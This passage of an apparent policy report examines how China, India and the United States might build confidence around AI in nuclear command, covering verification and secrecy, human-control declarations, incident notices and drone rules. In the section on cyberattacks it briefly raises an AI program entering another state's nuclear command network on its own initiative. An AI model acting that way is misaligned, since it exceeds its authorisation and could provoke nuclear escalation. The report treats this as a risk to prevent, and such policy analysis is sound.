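India's relations with Pakistan are also very bad. In October 2025, India (2025) told the First Committee that a Pakistani ambassador's statement was "full of lies" and that any nuclear escalation would come from Pakistan. A year later, India used its right of reply to accuse Pakistan again and insisted that nuclear weapons must not be "routine instruments of statecraft" (The New Indian Express, *India slams Pakistan at UN, says nuclear weapons must not be routine*, 2026).

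Whether Pakistan must be included depends on the measure. India has already stated, without waiting for Pakistan, that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and it could repeat this with China and the United States on the same terms. If the measure involved sharing information, India would probably fear that China might pass it to Pakistan, China's close partner, and would want equivalent information from Pakistan first. India and Pakistan could arrange that through their existing nuclear agreements. Pakistan has not rejected the subject and, like India, abstained on resolution 80/23.

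### A text from Washington and Beijing

India is unlikely to sign a declaration that the United States and China have already agreed on. It has not endorsed the American declaration on military AI or the documents from the first two military AI summits, and it insists that disarmament rules be universal and non-discriminatory. China might not want India to sign a nuclear text either.

Agreeing on substance would be much easier than agreeing on procedure. The Lima statement affirms "human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a term India could fairly count among the concepts on which states disagree. India's own wording, that humans take the decision, avoids the term. The American and Chinese governments would give up nothing by accepting this wording, since "human control" must at least mean that people actually take the decision.

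India has also told the Conference on Disarmament that it would consider non-binding transparency and confidence-building measures for outer space if they applied equally to all and did not replace a binding treaty. If it takes the same view of AI, it might support a voluntary text that it had helped to draft and that acknowledged AI's benefits. The Conference would be a convenient place to begin because China, India and the United States are all members, whatever their status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Conference has been unable to start substantive negotiations for many years.

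India's wish to be recognized as a nuclear-weapon state could also help bring it in. It calls itself "a responsible nuclear weapon State", and resolution 80/23 asks "nuclear-weapon States" to publish policies on human control. By publishing one, India would be acting as a member of that group without seeking China's consent.

India has offered to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal commitment, most recently in October 2026. If India made that commitment a condition of any statement on AI, the United States would probably not agree to it.

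## Why does secrecy make agreement hard?

A government will rely on a promise about AI in a rival's nuclear forces only if it can tell whether the rival is keeping that promise. But the access it needs to check can also reveal where the rival hides its missiles, what its radars miss or how a valuable program works. To check most nuclear software, a rival would probably need to see more than China, India or the United States could safely show. The main exception is the promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because governments have little reason to break it.

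### A minimum and a maximum

States keep paying for arms races even when an agreement would leave both sides better off. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that unrestricted inspections could remove this fear, but that states refuse them because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

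Under a verified agreement, the inspected state therefore has to reveal enough for its rival to detect cheating, without giving the rival an advantage worth exploiting. If any disclosure sufficient to detect cheating would also give the rival such an advantage, a verified agreement is impossible.

The minimum monitoring an agreement needs depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a cheating state loses the benefits of the agreement if its rival detects the secret programme, or if the programme succeeds and the new weapons appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agreement is worth 10 units and that a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year. If cheating offers an expected gain of 5 units, the chance of being discovered either way must be at least 50 per cent to deter it. Monitoring would then have to catch about 44 per cent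 of the programmes that had not yet succeeded. If the expected gain is only 1 unit, a 10 per cent chance of discovery is enough. The programme's chance of success already provides that, so the agreement needs no monitoring. A state that could safely allow only enough monitoring to catch 30 per cent of these programmes could make the agreement in the second case but not the first.

The model assumes that successful cheating soon becomes public, because a state with new weapons wants its rivals to know about them. Software may be different, since a program that took over part of a launch decision could run for years without outsiders noticing. The rival would then depend on monitoring alone, and the required detection rates in the example would rise to 50 and 10 per cent.

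### What inspections would have exposed

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, since nobody could hide a ship that took years to build. They failed to limit armies and air forces because those limits would have needed inspections. British naval leaders feared that inspections would reveal how far the country's stocks of war material had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

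Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, citing captured recordings, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. A similar mistake could happen with AI. India might refuse to discuss software that helps move its missiles only to protect their locations, but China could suspect something worse.

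The United States and the Soviet Union managed to agree on inspections despite their need for secrecy. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The United States then decided that it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American stealth technology, radar and factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed much narrower inspections. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used equipment that measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside, without learning the missile's design.

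Earlier scholars blamed domestic politics for most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opponents are persuasive mainly because governments refuse the inspections that would reassure them. Their cases come from three settings and cover almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem is therefore clearly common, but three settings are too few to establish how often it is decisive.

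### Why software narrows the gap

Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements, which trained experts can check against an objective standard. AI has no comparable measurement. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks reach their answers, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Even a program's owner may be unable to explain it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, cite a Chinese scholar, Lu Chuanying, who worries that if AI in nuclear control systems is opaque, people will doubt its decisions in an emergency.

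A single inspection would also prove little, because an engineer could replace the software minutes after the inspectors left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that checking some property of every running copy of a model is difficult and would probably require substantial access and tight security. It suggests building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer secrets. That would not help with missile-warning software, because the software itself is secret.

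Agreement is also hard because one model can serve many purposes. A program that finds ships in satellite images may also find missile launchers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and industry use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But governments accept nuclear inspectors because inspecting a reactor reveals little about the rest of their forces. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be used almost everywhere, with military uses that are hard to tell from civilian ones. This puts it in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control, along with drones and cyber weapons. Their prediction is about limits on military AI in general. An agreement covering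 only programs used for nuclear warning would be narrower, though the methods and sensors in those programs might still serve other forces.

The evidence that would reassure a rival is often the same evidence that would help it attack:

| What a rival might ask to see | What it could learn about safety | What else it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The program itself | How it rates an alert | Weaknesses to exploit and methods to copy |
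| Training data | Whether it covers unusual events | What the sensors can detect, and which targets matter |
| Test results | How often it gives a false alarm | Which real attacks it misses |
| A command exercise | Whether officers can reject an alert | Who decides, where, and how quickly |

Test results are especially hard to share because they can reveal weaknesses. A state's results might show that its program never mistook a space launch for an attack but often missed missiles on unusually low paths. A rival would be reassured about false alarms, but would also learn which path would make its missiles harder to detect.

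Human control depends on people as well as software. An inspector could read every line of a program and still not know whether an officer would have the time and authority to reject its recommendation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states could eventually verify rules on AI by six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, devices that monitor data centres, and interviews with staff. But many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious tests. The paper also considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, while a program that classifies radar signals might need only a few chips in a bunker.

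The problems that matter most between nuclear rivals are checking each other's enforcement and detecting active concealment. Two publications describe gaps in these areas. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres as possible now, but cites a finding that the strictest checks, designed to catch active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) does not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and it lists too little study of active concealment among its limitations.

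*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that AI could help states watch each other. Better image analysis might let a state count missiles without sending inspectors, but it would not reveal what software a command centre runs.

### Each state has different secrets

China's and India's smaller arsenals depend partly on hidden mobile missiles, so data from a program that plans missile movements could help an enemy predict where the launchers will be. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a closed state, because inspectors may learn other things that the government hides, such as corruption or dissent in the armed forces. This applies most clearly to China. A larger arsenal might eventually make China less dependent on concealment, but the political reasons for secrecy would remain.

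India has a free press, but its nuclear command is secretive. It also has to consider who else might see what it discloses. Su and colleagues report that India has been negotiating to buy long-range warning radars from Russia. If India buys them, test data from the radars could expose Russian secrets as well as Indian ones, and Moscow might object to India sharing the data.

The United States has less to fear from disclosing where its land-based missiles are, because the locations of its silos are already known. Its submarines depend on concealment, but its main worry about AI is losing a technical lead. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power. An American official who shares that view would see little reason to show Chinese engineers how a warning program works,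 even if the program posed no danger to China.

States that disclosed equal amounts would therefore not face equal risks. A third state makes the problem harder because the same document has to be safe for every government to read. If India could safely tell the United States a good deal but China very little, a report to both could contain only what India was willing to tell China. The report would still have to contain enough to satisfy the most suspicious government.

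### Why governments wait

Secrecy can also prevent talks from starting. Justin Key Canfil examines why states wait to govern emerging technologies in *The Opacity Trap*, a 2026 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, and in *Controlling Tomorrow*, a 2019 working paper revised in May 2026. *Controlling Tomorrow* notes that arms control mostly deals with weapons that at least one side already has, and attributes this to secrecy. A country developing a new technology hides it so that others cannot copy it, but its rivals do the same, so it cannot tell how close they are. It believes it has a lead worth protecting, and by the time it learns otherwise, the technology is usually emerging or already in use. Early limits appeal only to an unusually far-sighted state that expects to lose its lead soon.

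Canfil supports this with a formal model, data on early agreements since 1850, and two little-known cases: weapons that alter the weather and systems for launching missiles from the deep sea. The argument fits the United States well, since it believes it leads in AI and cannot see how far China's military programs have advanced. It fits India less well because India is not a leader. Karnad's objection to an Indian pledge suggests that countries behind in AI may also wait, to avoid giving something up before they know what it is worth.

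If Canfil is right, the three governments are more likely to renounce machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves than to limit warning software. None of them is known to have such a machine or to want one, so none has a lead to protect. Their armed forces already find warning software attractive, and each can reasonably hope that its own will be better than the others'.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2026 that some of the other obstacles are "frequently overstated". AI changes quickly, but armed forces adopt it slowly, so the military systems covered by an agreement would take years rather than months to change greatly. Private companies complicate matters, but they also publish some safety standards and tests, which diplomats could refer to in an agreement without discussing secret programs.

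The argument about slow adoption is persuasive for large systems such as missile-warning networks, which take years to buy and test, but less so for commercial language models, which staff officers can start using in an afternoon. Once a large system is in service, its software can also change much faster than its equipment.

Public standards would help the three states agree on terms, since they could discuss a program's error rate on a published test. But a good score on a public test is weak evidence of how the program handles secret radar data, and a state could pass the test with one version and install another. Perry World House has a good answer to the fear that any agreement would soon be obsolete, but that answer does not remove the trade-off between disclosure and security.

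### Promises that nobody can check

States often make promises that nobody can verify. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) in Sweden examined 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. This finding shows that governments think such promises are worth making, but not whether they keep them.

An unverified statement can still be informative if a liar would be less likely to make it. Imagine that a drone crosses a border and hits a radar station, and officers there think there is a 50 per cent chance that it was an accident. The other government calls to blame a software fault. If a government that had suffered an accident would make that call 90 per cent of the time, and an attacker would make it 30 per cent of the time, the officers should raise their estimate to 75 per cent. If an attacker would also call 90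 per cent of the time, their estimate should stay at 50 per cent. The caller could make the claim more convincing by grounding its other drones, which an attacker would not want to do.

The same reasoning suggests that a government learns little from a rival's pledge on human control. Suppose American analysts are already 95 per cent sure that China has no automatic launch system. If 95 per cent of governments without such a system would sign the pledge, and 80 per cent of those with one would too, a Chinese signature would raise the analysts' confidence only to about 96 per cent.

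The pledge may have more effect inside the government that makes it. An officer who proposes an automatic launch system would have to ask the country's leader to break a public promise. The risks of lying differ by country. American commanders testify to Congress, and journalists might learn of a false statement. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but warn that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A Chinese officer would face far greater danger for exposing such a secret. Exposure would still damage China diplomatically, since it presents itself as a responsible nuclear power, and it would damage India too.

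In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that rivals sometimes turn informal understandings into lightly monitored agreements when a change of leader or social unrest makes the future uncertain. The 2024 US-China statement could become the basis for such an agreement if either government began to doubt that the other's next leader would respect it.

### False confidence and false suspicion

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US research institute sceptical of arms control, warns that Washington tends to protect agreements by overlooking violations. On this view, American officials would keep honouring a pledge on AI long after China had stopped. The institute has also published the claim that Beijing favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". That claim fits poorly with China's abstention on resolution 80/23, since a government hoping to trap its rival in such promises would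 presumably have voted for the resolution.

The history of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better reason for caution. According to Fujimoto and Benz, decades of talks failed to give it a formal verification system, partly because the same research can serve medicine or war. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly continued a large biological weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. Fujimoto and Benz think military AI would probably be even harder to verify.

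The harm from a broken promise depends on which precautions other states dropped because they believed it. China affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2024, but the United States has not reduced its forces or relaxed its missile warning in response. If China secretly broke that promise, the danger to the United States would be serious, but largely the same as if China had never made it. The risk would be greater if American aircraft began flying closer to Chinese missile bases because commanders trusted a Chinese assurance about its warning software.

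A pledge can also make governments complacent about dangers it does not cover. Su and colleagues cite experts who think commitments to human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states add benchmarks and ways to apply them. Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons worry that stressing human control makes a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Su and colleagues report that the United States left the principle out of its revised 2023 declaration on military AI after such objections.

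An honest state also takes a risk when it makes an unverifiable promise, because it may be unable to prove that it kept it. Fujimoto and Benz cite the researcher Chris Meserole's argument that a military AI accident that looked like aggression would be extremely hard to de-escalate. They add that AI can fail in ways its owner cannot convincingly explain. If the owner had promised to keep all military AI under human control, its rival could also treat the accident as a broken promise. If the accident involved a conventional drone, a promise limited to nuclear launch decisions would avoid this problem.

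## Which measures could the three states take?

China, India and the United States could take several useful steps on AI and nuclear weapons without showing one another any software. The easiest would be for each government to declare that only people can authorise the use of its nuclear weapons, because all three have already said something similar. A standard notice for accidents involving AI would probably do more to calm a crisis, but a government would have to admit a fault to its rival within an hour or two. Researchers have also proposed a pledge about cyberattacks, rules for drones, an exchange of testing methods and joint crisis exercises.

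### Where the proposals come from

Many of these ideas appear in *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. They drew on workshops from 2019 and 2020 and on the history of Cold War agreements, and discussed the advantages and drawbacks of each measure.

Two years later, *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) examined some of the underlying questions through a simulated crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology in California produced the study, and the US State Department sponsored it. Senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office met AI researchers for discussions, two workshops and a table-top exercise. In the exercise, players advised the leader of one of four fictional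 countries. Over several rounds, they considered whether to put AI into nuclear command, how to respond when a rival did so, and how far to trust AI advice when its data might have been tampered with.

Players trusted advice from people more than advice from machines, though the researchers did not measure how much more. They had few objections to an imaginary program for reducing casualties but many to one that estimated the risk of escalation. Some were willing to leave AI tools running in the crisis to see how well they performed, but refused to rely on them. This may be hard to do, because an adviser who has seen a program's estimate cannot easily ignore it.

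Wehsener and colleagues sort the measures that participants suggested into four groups: limits on AI in weapons, standards for safe use, better crisis communication, and education and shared knowledge. Within each group, a scale ranks measures by the effort and cooperation they need. For communication, an ambassador sending a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an incident with an AI weapon is at the low end, and a hotline between the American president and the Russian and Chinese leaders is at the high end. The scales do not rate how well a measure would work. The discussions lacked Chinese and Russian participants, and the study's review of other countries' nuclear command covers China, Russia, France and Britain but not India.

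More recent proposals come from SIPRI's October 2025 report by Su and colleagues and from a dialogue between American and Chinese experts. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and Tsinghua University have run the dialogue since 2019. It produced Sisson's framework for thinking about AI crises, published in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* with replies from American and Chinese members. It also produced *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings published in September 2026, with separate proposals by Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

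The proposals have much in common, partly because the same few people worked on them. Lora Saalman reviewed the 2021 paper before publication and co-authored SIPRI's report, which cites the 2023 study. Horowitz now directs Perry World House and still argues for one of his 2021 ideas. The Brookings dialogue adds more independent support because some of its authors are Chinese. Indian and Chinese experts have not jointly produced a similar body of proposals.

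### Declarations that only people authorise nuclear use

The three governments could each publish a sentence such as "Only people will decide whether to use our nuclear weapons, and only people will give the order." They would not have to sign a joint text.

CNAS proposed such an agreement among nuclear powers. Su and colleagues suggest fuller national declarations that would also outline each state's plans for AI in its nuclear forces. They think the UN Security Council could strengthen the declarations by endorsing them. That might put India off, because the Council's five permanent members are the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

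The short sentence would reveal only that a state has no machine that retaliates by itself. Scharre and Horowitz see a possible drawback to giving up such a machine. A leader who expects to die in a first strike may be more willing to wait out an uncertain warning, rather than fire early, if retaliation is automatic. Scharre and Horowitz reply that a state that believes this will probably not sign. If it signs and cheats, they argue, the other states lose little, because those states would keep people in charge for their own reasons. China, India and the United States also have missile submarines, which make retaliation more likely even without an automatic trigger, though India's seem to carry nuclear weapons at sea only occasionally.

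A more common complaint is that the sentence is too vague to change anything. FAS (2025), a report on a Federation of American Scientists workshop, notes that four of the five main nuclear powers had made such statements without agreeing on what they meant in practice. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar who replied to Sisson, writes that in many systems with nominal human supervision, the person only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene.

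Governments could partly answer this by adding a second sentence promising that no launch order would rest on a computer's assessment alone. That promise should be fairly easy for the United States, which already wants two independent kinds of sensor to agree. China and India have not described their procedures, so their promises would disclose something new.

A declaration could also rule out nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft and submarines. Scharre and Horowitz would ban them only on craft that are meant to return, since every missile is uncrewed once it leaves its launcher. Su and colleagues favour an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, but say it might have to cover all dual-capable platforms, because otherwise a state could evade it by calling its drone conventional. None of the three countries is known to have such a weapon in service. But a ban that broad would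 restrict many conventional drones and missiles, so it would constrain all three far more than a statement about who gives the order.

### Keeping AI out of attacks on nuclear command

An intrusion into another state's NC3 is dangerous even if the intruder only wants information. The victim may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack, and its leaders may fear they will soon be unable to order retaliation. An AI program might also enter such a network without anyone telling it to.

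Members of the Brookings dialogue have proposed three similar rules that forbid different things. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who replied to Sisson, wants both countries to pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3. Sisson argues in the September 2026 paper, according to AsiaOne, that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes a red line against AI attacking nuclear command systems autonomously.

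| Operation against another state's NC3 | Kahl | Sisson | Jiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI attacks on its own initiative | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A person orders an attack that AI helps carry out | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| A person attacks without using AI | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

None of the rules forbids all cyberattacks on nuclear command, although an attack would frighten the victim about as much whether or not it used AI. Chinese investigators who found foreign code in a warning centre would probably not know whether a person or a program had chosen the target, so they could not tell which rule the intruder had broken. Violations of a ban on all interference would be easier to identify, but armed forces and intelligence agencies would resist such a ban more strongly.

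The narrower rules could be useful even if no outsider could check compliance, because they could change how each state manages its own tools. A commander who had promised that no program would attack nuclear networks by itself would have to build that limit into the software and test it. Each government has a selfish reason to do so, because an opponent that could no longer see an attack coming might fire.

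It would also reveal very little, as long as each state relied on its own intelligence to identify the networks it must avoid. But many networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and Wehsener and colleagues expect newer nuclear command systems to be more closely connected with conventional ones. An American cyber unit might enter a nuclear network after mistaking it for a conventional missile network. China and India could prevent this by listing their nuclear networks, but the lists would also help an attacker find those networks. A pledge limited to systems that a state knows, or should know, to be nuclear would not require a list, but honest mistakes could still happen.

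### Notice of incidents involving AI

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but have not said what they would send through it. Kahl proposes a shared classification of failures, and standard procedures for communicating when a military AI system has unintended effects. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline, on which a government could explain that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Su and colleagues would begin by adapting existing hotlines, and think that a link for AI-related operations could be particularly useful between India and Pakistan.

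The governments would first have to decide which faults to report. Sisson distinguishes ordinary software errors, errors that nobody can explain and distorted signals from nature, and separates all three from deliberate and unauthorised uses of a system. These categories would help investigators, but an officer in the first hour of an incident often won't know which one applies. A more practical test would be whether the other side might notice the event and mistake it for an attack. Under this test, governments would report a drone adrift near a naval base but not an error that engineers find in a laboratory.

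Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of hotlines with China. As AsiaOne reports, she argues that Chinese officials avoid communicating with the United States until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days. China's refusal of an American call during the February 2023 balloon incident supports her view.

A written notice would avoid part of this problem, because the receiving government only has to deliver it. The problem would remain if the fault were Chinese, because a Chinese officer would have to send the notice. Beijing could approve a form in advance and allow a duty officer to send it with some entries marked "unknown". It is uncertain whether the leadership would delegate even that much authority.

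The receiver also has to know that the notice is genuine. A forged notice could be as dangerous as a forged threat if it persuaded a navy to ignore a real attack. Su and colleagues mention the deepfakes that circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Kahl suggests that both countries promise not to use AI to imitate each other's official communications, and agree on ways to verify a text or a voice.

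### A drone near a missile submarine

Suppose that an American underwater drone is mapping the seabed in the northern South China Sea. At 01:10 it leaves its route and heads towards a Chinese missile submarine that its operators do not know is there. They lose contact with it at 01:50. The submarine's crew hears a small object following them, and Chinese commanders wonder whether the United States has found the submarine and is preparing to sink it. At 02:40 the US Navy sends this notice:

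| Field | Entry | What it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Left its route at 01:10; last contact at 01:50; notice sent at 02:40 | When the trouble began | Why the notice took 90 minutes |
| Place | Coordinates at last contact; heading north-west; top speed 7 km/h | Whether this could be the object the crew hears | Where it is now, and why it was in the area |
| Type of system | Uncrewed underwater vehicle, 5 metres long, for seabed mapping, unarmed | What the Americans say it is | Whether it is really unarmed, and what it has recorded |
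| Under control? | No; it does not respond to orders; cause under investigation | Whether the Americans claim to be steering it | Whether the cause is a fault, a hacker or a lie |
| Steps taken | Order to surface sent repeatedly; two similar drones recalled; recovery ship waiting 30 km away | What the Americans are doing to end the encounter | Whether the drone will respond |
| Contact | Duty officer's name, number and language; next message by 03:40 | Whom to call | Whether that officer can make decisions |

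The notice gives the Chinese navy an innocent explanation and some details to check against its own sonar readings. If the object is moving at 20 kilometres an hour, either it is not the drone in the notice or the notice is false. The entry on steps taken is the most persuasive, because China may be able to observe whether the other drones leave and the recovery ship stays where it is.

The US Navy has to send the notice quickly. At 7 kilometres an hour, the drone could be about 6 kilometres from its last known position when the message is sent, within an area of about 110 square kilometres. After twelve hours it could be 84 kilometres away, and the area would be about 200 times larger. The notice could then apply to almost any small object in that part of the sea.

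Chinese officers should only acknowledge receipt of the notice, and the procedure should not require a fuller answer. If they asked the Americans to keep the drone away from a particular point, they would reveal the submarine's position. The notice would also have to reach the submarine, whose captain may receive messages only at intervals while trying to stay hidden. In 1995 Norway's warning about its rocket never reached Russian radar crews, and a notice that stopped at naval headquarters could fail in the same way.

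The United States would reveal that it had a drone in the area and give the drone's size, speed and approximate position, but would not have to reveal its software, its full route or the data it had collected. The United States might still prefer to say nothing if the drone had really been looking for submarines. China would face the same choice if one of its survey drones approached an American submarine.

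If a Chinese drone approached an Indian missile submarine in the Bay of Bengal, only the contact field of the form would need to change. It would be blank, because China and India have no known channel for such a message. Their army commanders talk about the land border, and their navies would need a similar contact before a notice could be useful. India's accidental missile launch into Pakistan in 2022 shows why a government should be able to send an incomplete form before it knows the cause of an incident.

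### Rules for meeting uncrewed systems

Rules of behaviour could prevent some dangerous encounters, whereas a notice is used to explain one that has already begun. CNAS proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Horowitz repeated the idea in 2026 and suggested building on the US-China maritime talks. In his version, states would also share information about where they deploy military systems that use machine learning. Su and colleagues recommend both the 1972 agreement and a 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities as models. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese armed forces, also cited the 1972 agreement when he called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI.

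Rules for drones could set minimum distances, forbid mock attacks and require a drone to turn away when it meets a crewed ship. Such rules are easier to check than most promises about AI, because a rival can watch how the drone moves. Scharre and Horowitz also suggest that a state could announce that its armed drones will fire only if fired upon. If every state kept to this and every drone worked properly, no drone would start an exchange of fire. Kahl would go further and require a person to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters between American and Chinese forces, which would stop a drone from returning fire by itself.

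Missile submarines are a particularly hard case because their positions are secret. Drone operators could not follow a rule to stay 20 kilometres away from them unless the submarines' owner revealed where they were. States could instead close whole areas to drones, but the closed areas would show roughly where the submarines patrol. Scharre and Horowitz warn that the places that most need such limits are often disputed waters. China might ask to close much of the South China Sea, for example, and the United States would refuse because it insists on freedom of navigation there.

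Rules that drones can follow without knowing where a submarine is would be more realistic. States could agree, for example, that a drone will not keep following an underwater contact in peacetime, and will stop and surface if it loses touch with its operators. Armed forces have reasons to resist even these rules. Su and colleagues report that Australia, Britain and the United States planned in late 2023 to test AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines. China is reportedly developing underwater drones that would wait in narrow passages, expose enemy positions and even ram targets.

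A drone that surfaces also risks being captured. In December 2016 the Chinese navy picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines and kept it for five days. Scharre and Horowitz describe a similar problem from the First World War, when the laws of naval warfare in effect required submarines to surface before attacking merchant ships. Surfacing left the submarines open to attack, and the rules collapsed. An agreement on drones would therefore probably need to include a promise to return any drone that a navy finds adrift.

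The political objections may be greater than the technical ones. China has long argued that safer encounters encourage American patrols near its coast, and India has asked that any framework on autonomous weapons exclude uncrewed vehicles. One could reply to China that its own drones increasingly operate far from home and would benefit from the same protection. India could accept rules about safe distances without agreeing to limits on the vehicles themselves. The three states could start with the 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of rules for navies in the western Pacific. Su and colleagues name China, France, Russia and the United States among those that have joined it, but not India.

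### Sharing testing methods without code

The three states could describe how they test military AI without handing over a program or its results. Kahl suggests that the United States and China exchange their principles and procedures for testing AI in surveillance, command and weapons. Scharre and Horowitz compare this with how the United States handles legal reviews of new weapons. It encourages other countries to conduct such reviews but does not publish its own reviews of particular weapons.

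For a warning system, a government might answer questions such as these:

- Does a separate team test the software before officers use it?
- Do the tests include space launches, failed sensors and deliberately false data?
- Do engineers repeat the tests after every update?
- Do officers practise with wrong answers from the program?

If China answered "yes" to all four questions, the United States would learn something about how much care China takes with the system, but not the radar's range or which missiles the program misses. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the military risks of AI come mainly from how organisations use it rather than from any single model. If so, answers about training and procedure could be more useful than they first appear.

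The main worry is that better testing would give a rival better weapons. Participants in the 2023 exercise recognised this, but thought that more reliable software in nuclear command would lower the risk of nuclear war. Their argument is persuasive for warning systems, since a Chinese false alarm endangers Americans and Indians too. It is much weaker for targeting software, so any exchange on testing should begin with warning systems and exclude weapons. Su and colleagues cite earlier cooperation on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code, as a precedent for rivals helping each other with nuclear safety.

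A government could also describe careful procedures that it does not follow, or have few procedures to describe. Attendees at the workshop covered by FAS knew of no established process or set of measurements for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command. The exchange might therefore start with basic questions. India could begin by publishing a summary of its framework for evaluating military AI. The United States already publishes general policy on testing autonomous weapons. China would probably have to write something new for foreign readers.

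If even this proved too sensitive, civilian scientists from the three countries could work together on AI safety. Scharre and Horowitz compare such work to the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975, when American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. Joint research would build contacts, but the three governments would learn little from it about one another's nuclear forces.

### Crisis exercises among experts

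Sun Chenghao proposes joint crisis simulations and suggests that joint exercises cover accidental escalation on land borders and in disputed waters. The three countries could start with a track 2 exercise, in which the players are unofficial experts. The organisers could use fictional countries, as Wehsener and colleagues did, so that Chinese players don't have to say what Beijing would do over Taiwan, or Indian players discuss Pakistan.

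One exercise could use the drone incident. Each team would receive the sonar contact first, the notice an hour later and an AI estimate that the object is hostile. For half the teams, the notice could omit the entry on steps taken. If those teams escalated more often, that would be some evidence that the entry matters. This would be a better test than most existing proposals have had, although a few dozen experts playing a game would still be a small sample.

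The 2023 exercise also revealed misunderstandings that might not have come up in a written paper. AI researchers used "explainability" to mean technical methods that show how a program reaches its output, while officials used it to mean an expert's ability to tell them why the program had reached its conclusion. These participants lived in the same country and mostly spoke the same professional English, so Chinese, Indian and American experts would probably discover more such differences.

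Experts cannot commit their governments, and Chinese participants may be reluctant to depart from official positions. Scharre and Horowitz accept that this limits what unofficial meetings can achieve, but note that some participants later enter government, as Horowitz did. A later exercise could include officials acting informally, in what diplomats call a track 1.5 meeting. Their presence would make the exercise more useful but also more sensitive, because an official's moves in a game might reveal real plans or mislead a rival about them.

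### Three-way talks, parallel steps or a wider group

The three governments could meet in one forum, take parallel steps in pairs, or join a larger group that includes Russia, Pakistan and others.

| Format | Main advantage | Main difficulty | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One three-way forum | One text and one set of meanings | China would be treating India as a nuclear equal | Unofficial exercises |
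| Parallel national and bilateral steps | Each pair can move at its own speed | Terms and procedures may drift apart | Declarations and incident notices |
| Wider group | Includes the rivals that worry India and the United States | Slow, and easy to block | General principles and testing standards |

An official three-way forum would be the tidiest arrangement but is the least likely. It would raise the question of India's status and exclude Pakistan. Su and colleagues consider any new forum devoted to AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic, because relations among the nuclear powers are poor and their technical abilities differ widely.

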